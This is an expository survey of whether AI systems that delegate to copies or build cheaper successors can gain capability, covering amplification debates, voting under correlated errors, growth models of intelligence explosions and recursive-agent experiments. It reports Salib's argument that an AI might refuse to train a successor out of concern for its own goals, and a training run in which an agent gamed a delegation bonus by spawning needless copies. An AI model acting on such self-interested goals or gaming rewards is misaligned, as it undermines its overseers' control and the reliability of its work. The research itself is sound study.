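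Christiano gives an artificial example in which a person's brain contains a random function f, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn the value for a string is to read it to that person, at one bit per second, and wait for the answer. If the whole procedure lasts a day, nobody in it can listen to a string longer than 86,400 bits. Extra copies of the person don't help, because f is random and its values for the two halves of a string carry no information about its value for the whole string. L then contains every policy that needs f only for strings of up to 86,400 bits, and amplifying one of these policies can only give another of the same kind.

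How much this matters depends on what f contains. If its values are arbitrary, being unable to look them up does no harm. In Christiano's worst case, f encodes information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A system without that information might then lose out to one that has it, no matter how many copies it ran.

Christiano's other hard case is more realistic. Copies of a person who has never encountered calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each copy works for only one day. It may be impossible to teach any of them the theory in that time. If so, the understanding has to be spread across many copies, none of which understands the theory. But one of them still has to write each sentence, and the sentences have to be correct. Christiano offered no solution and said that this sounded like a hard problem.

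### The dispute over short-lived copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines copies of a clever agent that each run for at most one day. Each copy starts out knowing only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by the end of the day. He asks how a system of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error. He chose this example because it has no everyday metaphor, whereas people can picture a second derivative as acceleration. He doubts that anyone who lacked calculus could design with this method, let alone invent it.

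The one-day limit comes from Christiano's plan to train a model on examples of what the agents do. If each example took a month to produce, there would be too few of them.

Yudkowsky excluded one solution in advance, in which the agents follow simple rules for moving symbols around and so jointly run a program that does the inventing. The intelligence would then be in the program, and the agents would be like "an immortal dog" that someone had trained to operate a computer. This exception considerably weakens the no-gain argument, because agents who can follow simple rules can jointly carry out any computation, given enough time and storage. Their individual limits therefore do not limit the group. But somebody has to write the program, and agents who know only algebra have no obvious way to write one that invents methods of optimization, short of trying programs at random.

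Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far intellectual work can be divided, and that experiments should settle the question. He thought a system of agents could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing this method. He also wanted Yudkowsky to be more specific about which tasks would fail.

Whether equal copies can do the work of a longer-lived one depends partly on how much each copy can do in its lifetime. In the online discussion of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a sceptic thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could probably match one scientist working for a year. But the sceptic doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they worked as components of a program. The difference is the time each scientist needs to catch up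 on earlier work. If reading what the others have found takes two days, a scientist with a week still has five days for new work, while one with ten minutes can't finish reading.

The defender answered that the knowledge could be divided as well as the work. One agent might track one constraint on a theory and another agent a second, without either knowing the whole theory. On this view, agents can divide up anything they can write down formally, including calculus, because intuition is only a faster way to reach results that the formal rules would also give. A skill that an expert has learned through long practice and cannot put into words is harder to divide. Another participant objected that the most valuable scientific problems might also be hard to divide, because a scientist could spend the whole week absorbing the earlier work and then vanish before adding to it.

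The defender expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, they reported reasonable progress on questions easier than Yudkowsky's, but much slower progress than they had hoped. This is weak evidence against dividing the work, because people or models might have found the right division later.

### How errors add up and how votes remove them

Dividing a task gives it more places to go wrong. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that each step fails 1% of the time independently of the others, and that any failure spoils the result. The chance of failure is

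1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

For this reason, Christiano wanted to combine capability amplification with a second procedure, reliability amplification, in which several copies propose answers and vote on them. If each of three voters is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, then a majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The first term is the probability that all three voters are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. If each voter is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

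Voting after every step prevents more failures than voting only at the end. In the ten-step task, if three copies each did all ten steps and voted on the final result, the failure rate would fall from 9.6% to 2.6%. If they voted after every step instead, each step would fail only 0.03% of the time and the whole task 0.3% of the time. Both methods use three times the computation of a single attempt.

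Meyerson and colleagues took this to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that makes an error in 1% of its moves should expect to fail after about a hundred. They had a model answer each step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead. If there is only one rival answer, the correct one wins with probability

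1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99% accuracy per move, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a one in three chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives about a 99% chance. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so total computation grows in proportion to s ln s. If the copies vote on each step in parallel, clock time grows only in proportion to s. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake, although the prompts supplied the strategy and the copies only had to carry it out.

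Voting can also reduce accuracy. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that voting helps on a two-way question only if each voter is right more than half the time. Three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time are right only 35.2% of the time as a group, and with enough voters the majority is almost always wrong. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one only needs to be more popular than each of the others. Voting is therefore least useful on the problems that a designer usually gets wrong and most needs help with.

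All these gains also depend on independent errors, and copies of one system have every reason to make the same ones. If three voters always make the same mistakes, the majority is right exactly as often as each voter is, 90% of the time in the example, and two thirds of the computation goes to waste. For cases in between, *Model Capability Dominates*, a study of competition mathematics, uses a formula for the effective number of voters:

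N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two attempts. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent votes. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), the same model with the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever its random seed. Telling the copies to try different strategies did not solve the problem.

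The correlation can be much higher than 0.3. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models voted on behalf of people, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of those people. Even combining different models may add little. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek whether to buy or sell particular stocks, and found that the three together were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time.

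When Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen Towers of Hanoi steps, however, it got no step wrong both times. Moving a disk by a known rule is easy, and most errors are slips that a second attempt is unlikely to repeat. A misconception, by contrast, produces the same error every time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so a reliable way to recognise right answers would have been far more useful than the vote.

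Checking can work where voting fails. Aksu shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by β/α, where β is the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and α the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose that a system solves a hard problem only 10% of the time, odds of 1 to 9, and that the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Passing one check raises the odds to even, and passing a second, independent check raises them to 9 to 1. The system needs about 11 attempts on average to find an answer that passes both. But if the checker is a copy that tends to accept the same wrong answers the system produces, α may be nearly as large as β, and the check barely changes the odds. A proof checker or a test that runs the program is more likely to catch such errors than another copy of the same model.

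A designer deciding whether to change itself may also consider adopting a bad change worse than rejecting a good one. It could then require more than a bare majority of its copies to approve the change. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a way to set this threshold that accounts for shared errors and for how harmful each mistake would be.

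### Delegating compared with building a successor

Suppose an agent has 60 separate tasks that each take it one day. It could do them all itself, or first spend 20 days building a successor that is no more capable but needs half the time and half the computation for each task. It could also divide the tasks among four copies, including itself, which would add 10% more work for coordination. In the table, an agent-day is the computation one running agent uses in a day.

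| Plan | Days until all 60 tasks are done | Agent-days of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 60 | 60 |
| Build the faster successor, which then works alone | 50 | 50 |
| Divide the tasks among four copies on four machines | 16.5 | 66 |
| Divide the tasks among four copies that share one machine | 66 | 66 |
| Four copies build the successor, and four copies of it do the tasks | 13.75 | 55 |

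Building the successor takes 20 days and then saves half a day per task, so it saves time overall only if the agent has more than 40 tasks. With 30 tasks, the agent would have done better to start work at once, while with 400 it would save a net 180 days.

The four copies are much faster than the single successor only because they have four machines. They use 66 agent-days, more than the agent would have used alone, so with computation fixed at one machine they would take 66 days and save no time. The successor saves both time and computation, and would continue to do so on later tasks. It would take 30 days to do another 60, whereas the copies would use as many agent-days as they did on the first 60.

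The plan in the last row is the quickest because the copies also share the work of building the successor, which then takes 5.5 days instead of 20. This assumes that the work divides as neatly as the tasks do. If building still takes 20 days, four copies that started on the tasks immediately would finish all 60 before the successor was ready.

### Turning a delegated gain into a lasting one

Distillation means training a model to reproduce in one run what a slower or larger process produced, and a designer can try to use it to keep what its copies achieved. In the ten-step task, a vote among three copies lowered the error rate of a step from 1% to 0.03%, but the designer needed three runs every time. If a successor learned to give the winning answer in a single run, it would err on 0.03% of steps and so be more capable than its designer. The ceiling premise would then be false, even though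 every copy that helped to train the successor was only the designer's equal.

Distillation also connects the rounds in Christiano's chains. Each round amplifies a policy, which takes a lot of computation, and then trains a policy that needs less computation, retains part of the gain and can serve as the starting point for the next round. AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano offered as a model, worked this way. It searched through possible continuations and found better moves than its neural network would have chosen without searching. Training then taught the network to predict some of what the search had found, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

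The rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo had an outside standard. Yudkowsky contrasted it with a network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. One could train a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 rounds of thought, run it for another 200 rounds, and repeat. But if the original would eventually stop improving, so will its successors, because the procedure includes no outside test of whether their moves are good. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

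Shared errors limit distillation as well. Voting removes the mistakes that only one copy makes, so most of the mistakes left in the training answers will be shared by the copies. The successor learns these mistakes, and a vote among its own copies will not remove them. For recursive gain, the copies would also have to do some design work, such as choosing which changes to a system to test, or the successor would have to do such work with less compute.

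### Whether an AI would choose to build a more capable successor

An AI able to build a more capable successor might have reasons not to. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such a successor would threaten its designer in the way that highly capable AI is said to threaten people. His argument concerns the successor's goals, whereas the Löbian obstacle concerns what a designer can prove about its successor's reasoning.

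Salib imagines an AI whose developers rewarded it in training for making paper clips. It learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip, which had always gone together with reward. It now trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient than bending them, and it comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the standard of the reward, but the first AI would see it as a powerful rival for the same metal. Copying the reward exactly does not prevent this, because the reward does not determine what a system learns to value. The first AI also cannot copy its actual goals into a newly trained successor as long as nobody knows how to locate them among billions of parameters.

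A designer could escape the problem by learning to control what its successors value. Salib expects this to be harder than self-improvement, and both to be harder than recognizing the danger, which ordinary people can do. He therefore predicts AI progress will pause at a roughly human level, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it. The argument covers only systems that have goals and act on them deliberately. It does not apply when people decide to train the successor, or when a system improves AI as a routine task without modeling its own goals.

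A copy made without further training has the same goals as the original, so the problem of bending and casting doesn't arise. One of the two dangers Salib still sees is that large groups, such as governments and companies, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Christiano, arguing that if no agent in a huge bureaucracy understands what the whole is doing, the good intentions of each agent may have no effect on the result. Christiano answered that bad behaviour does not appear without a cause, and that the aim was to combine the agents without introducing any process that selects for it.

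The other danger comes from goals that refer to the agent itself. If the first AI wants to maximize the metal that it bends personally, an exact copy wants the same for itself, so the two compete. Salib thinks such goals are likely to be the default, since developers usually have to reward a system for what it does, not for what others do. But this conflicts with his own argument that a reward doesn't settle which of several goals a system learns. If the AI was the only one bending metal during training, the reward fitted "metal gets bent" just as well as "I bend metal". Copies might therefore compete or cooperate, depending on which goal the first AI happened to learn.

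Delegating to a copy is also less risky for a designer than building a permanent successor. The designer can give the copy one task, limited resources and a fixed time to run, and the copy is no better at getting around these limits than the designer would be. Salib similarly considers running the same program on faster hardware a relatively low-risk improvement, though he warns that a much faster mind might develop new priorities.

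Distillation brings the original problem back, because training changes the model and may change its goals. An AI that accepted Salib's reasoning might therefore work with thousands of copies of itself but refuse to train a successor on their output. It could instead store their findings in a shared memory, which later copies could use without any change to the underlying model.

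## Growth models in which successors are cheaper but no abler

In the example of the 60 tasks, a successor that needed half the time and half the computation had saved as much as building it took after 40 tasks. If the tasks are themselves AI research, and each successor builds one that needs even less time and computation, the same machines can run more and more researchers, although none is more capable than the first. Under the progress premise, only a rise in capability counts as progress, so a thousand such generations would make none. Growth models describe how the pace of research would change over those generations.

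### Solomonoff's duplicates

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a machine about as good as a person at mathematics and science. The first one would be expensive to train, but copying its memory into a second would cost very little. He thought people could build ten thousand duplicates in little more than ten years, with a total capacity close to that of the world's computer scientists.

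At the time, the price of a given amount of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial, so that doubling their number would cut the halving time to two years. In his model,

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = k·c

where c is the size of the community, machines included, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on new machines, on a scale where R = 1 would buy the equal of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. The constant k is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, which makes x double every four years if the community stays at its original size.

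For any positive R, c goes to infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines would cost $100 million by 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year on them, R would be 0.1 and c would reach infinity about 11 years later. Spending ten times as much would shorten the wait to less than five years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to about 21. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations must fail as the date approaches, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

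Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simpler version, in which AI supplies all the labour behind faster chips. Each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year, and the whole infinite series is over in

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

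Each later researcher in this series thinks as well as the first, only faster. But each doubling of chip performance has taken more research than the last, as in Thorstad's semiconductor example, and Ord adds that a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture however quickly someone designs it.

### Jones's equation applied to AI

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Ord and several other recent writers apply it to AI:

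dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how much extra researchers help when working at the same time. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6, because some of them duplicate one another's work or lose time to coordination, which economists call "stepping on toes".

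The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A grows. If β is 0.4, then each time A doubles, the annual growth rate the same team can achieve falls by 24%. If β is 0.8, it falls by 43%.

For AI research, A can stand for efficiency, so that the total amount of AI labour is

L = C · A

where C is the computation devoted to research. If a cluster can run 1,000 AI researchers, it can run 2,000 once a successor needs half the computation. Putting C · A in place of L gives

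dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Growth therefore accelerates if the extra researchers that each efficiency gain makes possible outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding the next gain. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

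The table shows the results for λ = 0.6 and two values of β. For comparison, it includes the same research by a team that never grows, for example because savings aren't spent on hiring more researchers. The first doubling takes one year in every row.

| Who does the research | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever more copies on a fixed cluster | 0.4 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
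| Ever more copies on a fixed cluster | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| A team of fixed size | 0.4 | 1.32 times as long | 12 years | 47 years |
| A team of fixed size | 0.8 | 1.74 times as long | 147 years | 344 years |

After ten doublings, the cluster runs 1,024 times as many researchers as it did at the start, each exactly as capable as the first. In the top row, growth accelerates so quickly that any number of doublings fits into 7.7 years. In the second row, progress slows down, but the cheaper successors still achieve in 20 years what would take a fixed team 344 years.

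The literature uses the letter r for two different quantities. Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the slowing one. Papers that estimate the "returns to research" use r for the ratio λ/β, which is 1.5 and 0.75 in the same two cases. Both quantities equal 1 when λ equals β, but other values of r can't be compared directly between papers that define it differently.

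### An explosion of labour

Ord stresses that the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence, because A measures only efficiency. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do best by pursuing both efficiency and intelligence. The equation L = C · A also leaves out human researchers, but Ord notes that one can model a mixed workforce in which the AI share rises as the AI becomes more efficient.

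If the progress premise is a claim about what gets done, a labour explosion refutes it, because a thousand equal researchers finish work that one would never finish. Whether the successors also gain in the power to improve further depends on λ and β. Recursive gain, in Sunehag's sense, requires that a successor can make the next comparable improvement with less work. On a fixed cluster that runs all the time, the computation used for a doubling of efficiency is proportional to the time it takes. In the accelerating case, each successor therefore doubles its efficiency with 13% less computation than its designer needed. In the slowing case, it needs 15% more. Its thinking takes half as much computation as its designer's did, but the remaining savings are so much harder to find that the total still rises.

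The condition that λ exceeds β resembles Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. But the condition concerns only how much more a larger number of the same minds can discover, and it requires no assumption about how intelligent minds design better ones.

### Generation time

These equations treat research as continuous, so a saving speeds up research as soon as anyone finds it. In practice, savings arrive in steps. Ord compares the loop to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, the corresponding delay, called the generation time, may be months or years. Ord proves that the generation time determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote, meaning that A passes every finite level before some fixed date.

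Let T(n) be the duration of the nth trip round the loop and ΔA(n) the amount that it adds to A. There is a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- the durations T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total;
- the steps ΔA(1) + ΔA(2) + ΔA(3) + … add up to infinity.

If the durations add up to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, and finitely many finite steps cannot take A to infinity. If the steps have a finite total, A can rise by no more than that total. If the durations have a finite total and the steps add up to infinity, infinitely many trips finish by a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before then.

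The increases in A don't have to grow. A loop that adds 1 to A every time satisfies the second condition, and so does one that adds 1, then ½, then ⅓ and so on, because that series has no finite total. Durations that shrink in the same way also have no finite total, so they don't produce an asymptote. In one of Ord's examples, a loop with those durations multiplies A by 2^A on every trip and still has no asymptote, while a loop that adds only 1/n on its nth trip does have one, because its durations shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier found a similar threshold for Solomonoff's model, which has an asymptote if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

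A line of designers could therefore run away even if no successor made a larger improvement than its designer had, provided that each took sufficiently less time than the last. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Designing a replacement for today's chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better pretraining process takes months. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, but a system that kept rewriting its scaffold around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of useful changes. In a 2025 study of automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that make the next generation slightly faster to train and run, so that each round is shorter than the last. They did not suggest that such improvements could continue forever either.

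If each generation took some minimum time, the accelerating case in the table would still accelerate, but A would not become infinite in a finite time. If each trip around the loop instead raised A by a fixed percentage, growth would speed up while the trips were getting shorter, then continue at a much faster exponential rate until A approached some limit. Even a constant speed-up can have a large effect. For example, if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

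### When improvements amplify one another

In the table, λ > β marks the point at which growth starts to accelerate. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a more general condition that includes the delay and the possibility that some improvements never reach a successor. He measures progress by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen at a fixed standard of performance, which makes it a measure of efficiency. The condition for self-amplifying progress is

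χ·a / σ > 1

Here a is the proportion by which a small improvement would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in its way, χ is the fraction of this effect that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The whole quantity works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects of the improvement die away.

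Ord's equation is a special case. If progress is the logarithm of A, then a is λ, σ is β, and the reproduction number is χλ/β. When every improvement reaches the working successor, this number is 1.5 in the accelerating case and 0.75 in the slowing one. If only half the effect reached the successor, the 1.5 would also fall to 0.75. So an AI can be good enough at research to sustain acceleration while the organisation around it is too slow to use the results.

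Adding money, researchers or hardware does not change the threshold in Burtsev's basic model, because it speeds up discovery and uses up the easy discoveries at the same rate. Fast progress therefore does not prove self-amplification, and a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. After the crossing, however much research goes on, a small lead over the existing trend grows at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ per year, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the delay in years. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the lead takes at least about ten months to double.

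Self-amplification may also be temporary. If a research paradigm has a limit, σ rises as the limit approaches and eventually pushes the reproduction number below 1, unless a new paradigm moves the limit. Feedback can have a large effect without self-amplification. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number stayed below 1, yet feedback cut the time to a first milestone from 24 years to 21 and the time to a second from 96 to 74. He chose the parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, since nobody has measured them directly.

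Several organisations can cross the threshold together even when none can alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each advance in one also produces an advance 0.4 times as large in the other. Equal advances in both then grow by a factor of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 per cycle.

### Competition for computation

In the equation L = C · A, all savings go toward running more researchers. But AI researchers also need computation for their experiments. If that computation stays fixed while the number of researchers grows a thousandfold, each researcher can test a thousandth as much.

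How much cheaper successors speed up research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is high when more of one input easily makes up for less of another. Suppose that thinking (L) and experiments (E) both start at 1 and contribute equally to research. With an elasticity of ½, research effort is 2LE/(L + E). Multiplying L by 1,024 while E stays at 1 then raises the effort from 1 to just under 2, and adding more researchers can never raise it past 2. With an elasticity of 2, the effort is (½√L + ½√E)², and the same change raises it from 1 to 272. An elasticity below 1 therefore limits how much additional labour can increase research effort unless the supply of experiments grows too.

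Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The basic version of their model indicates that computation and labour can replace each other, but a second version, which accounts for the growing size of the largest models, indicates that they can't. The choice between the versions depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, more efficient training lets them run more experiments on the same chips, so E rises along with L. If they have to test ideas near the scale of the largest models, the computation needed for each experiment may rise as fast as efficiency does.

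One reply is that a bottleneck can ease as the economy grows. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include other research sectors and the extra research that higher economic output pays for. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. It answers the objection only for models in which hardware and the wider economy can grow, not for cheaper software on a fixed stock of chips.

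### Dividing research among copies

Jones's λ accounts for wasted effort among researchers working at the same time, but it sets no limit on how fast research can go with enough researchers. Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the lack of a limit is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Similarly, some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones.

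Trammell therefore adds a second input, the technology for dividing research among many workers and combining the results. Useful effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If the technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual models hold. If it improves faster than the research frontier but more slowly than the supply of researchers, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

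Equally capable copies have advantages over a human team because they can share code and experimental records without years of training, and they presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies have highly correlated biases, which also made voting among them less effective in the studies of delegation. In Trammell's example, Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. He thinks further training could eventually make a team of AI systems more diverse than a human one.

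### Problems that need a more capable mind

Another objection is that some discoveries might be beyond the original system, however many copies work on them. In Jones's equation, δ would then fall to zero at some level of A, and no value of L would make up for it. Christiano defined this kind of obstruction for amplification. A growth model with a constant δ excludes it by assumption.

Solomonoff also had doubts about simply counting minds. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that one machine with n times the processing capacity of a person would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while separate scientists have to put them into words. He concluded that his estimate of the machine size needed to match the community had been too high. The same argument suggests that running more and more separate copies is a poor use of extra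 computation.

Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Ord suggests that where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited computation. If so, a system could still be less capable than a person at some intellectual work after an explosion in efficiency had ended.

These objections limit how much progress can come from successors that only save computation, but they do not restore the no-gain argument. A problem that no number of copies can solve stops progress only when all the remaining improvements depend on it. Until then, the saved computation can be used for more work on the problems that the copies can solve.

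### Estimates of the exponents

Past data are more informative about the ratio λ/β than about λ or β alone. If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced methods for estimating this ratio. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models each give a substantial probability that the ratio is above 1. But they rely on weak data and on models that probably leave out important inputs. Trammell adds that such estimates come from a period when researchers were scarcer than ways to use them. A ratio above 1 would therefore not establish that an explosion would occur on fixed inputs, though a ratio below 1 would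 still be evidence against it.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drew parameters at random from ranges they considered plausible. They estimated a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, a chance of about 60% that three or more years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a chance of about 20% that ten or more would. A critic in the paper's online discussion objected that many of the inputs were guesses, some of them from five employees of AI labs. The critic also saw no justification for the value of λ, which represents diminishing returns to parallel labour and partly determines the result.

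*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that doesn't require AI to do all the research. The elasticity of new algorithmic improvements with respect to existing efficiency, added up over all the feedback loops, must exceed 1. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Ord's model has two such loops: the existing stock of ideas contributes 1 − β and the extra AI labour contributes λ, so the total is again 1 + λ − β. The elasticity from the first loop alone has been well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

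In their model, more efficient algorithms also make AI systems more capable, so the calculation does not isolate the effect of successors that are cheaper but no abler. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a figure of around 9% since the launch of coding agents, which is below the threshold but has been rising. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a note in which two members of the group call the calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

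Better estimates at one moment would still not show where growth is heading. Ord notes that growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but would never reach a vertical asymptote if the pattern continued. Whether growth reaches one depends on all later steps, which nobody can observe in advance. It is easier to measure how much equally capable copies add to research now. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would show how far research can be divided among agents, separately from the effect of the problem getting harder.

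## Experiments with agents that delegate to copies of themselves

In the growth models, the exponent λ stood for how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. Experiments with language models can test this on a smaller scale by giving an agent one task and letting it delegate parts to copies of itself.

### Recursive Agent Optimization

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained language models to delegate to copies of themselves. Their agent works by writing short Python programs, which can call a function that starts a new instance of the same model on a subtask. The new instance begins with an empty context (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns a result when it finishes. It can also start instances of its own, so a single task may grow into a tree of agents. Every agent in the tree has the same weights,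 the numbers that training adjusts.

The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. Each agent in the tree received its own reward:

R = s + b·c

Here s is the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and c is the average success of the copies it started directly. The number b sets the size of the delegation bonus. If b is 0.4, an agent that fails at its own task while half of its copies succeed gets a reward of 0.2. The bonus is useful when an untrained model rarely delegates. Gandhi and colleagues set b to zero in two of the three test domains because the model already delegated enough in them.

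In another experiment, the agent received a bonus for the number of successful copies instead of their success rate. It learned to start many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its own success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps.

In the first domain, a crafting game, the agent had to make an item from ingredients that it might have to make first. Training used only medium tasks, which had four to six levels of such dependencies, while hard tasks had seven to nine. In the second, the agent answered questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons sessions, each at least 55,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. In the third, it answered research questions by searching the web. Each experiment compared the delegating agent with the same base model trained to work alone.

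| Domain | Single agent | Recursive agent | Steps where both succeeded | Time where both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting tasks, ample context | 20% | 88% | 252 and 694 | 180 and 73 seconds |
| Long transcripts (average score) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 7 and 62 | 13 and 175 seconds |
| Research questions | 24% | 40% | 5 and 121 | 13 and 233 seconds |

The recursive agent did better in all three domains, though the research test had only 50 questions, of which the recursive agent got 20 right and the other agent got 12. The recursive agent was about 18 times slower on the research questions that both agents answered.

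### Context, task structure and training

Some of the recursive agent's advantage came from the limited context of a single run. When Gandhi and colleagues restricted both agents to 8,000 tokens, the single agent solved none of the hard crafting tasks, while the recursive agent solved 88%. But limited context can't explain all of it, because the single agent solved only 20% even with a context large enough for every task.

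*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that an agent that delegates to copies of itself can, in principle, carry out computations exponentially longer than any one context, if copies can start further copies without a fixed limit on depth. A single run keeps everything it writes in its context and has to stop when the context is full, while an agent that delegates can keep only the copy's answer and reuse the space. The extra power comes from storage, since the agents waiting for an answer hold the unfinished work. If the number of levels is fixed, recursion achieves no more than a single agent could by summarizing its notes as it went.

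Task structure determined whether delegation saved time. In the crafting game, an agent can make the separate ingredients of an item in any order, and 84% of the copies ran in parallel with others. The recursive agent so finished hard tasks 2.5 times as fast as the single agent, despite taking 2.8 times as many steps. In the research domain, each search usually depended on the result of the one before, and fewer than 2% of the copies ran in parallel. Delegation mattered least on easy tasks. When the answer to a question lay in a single email, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

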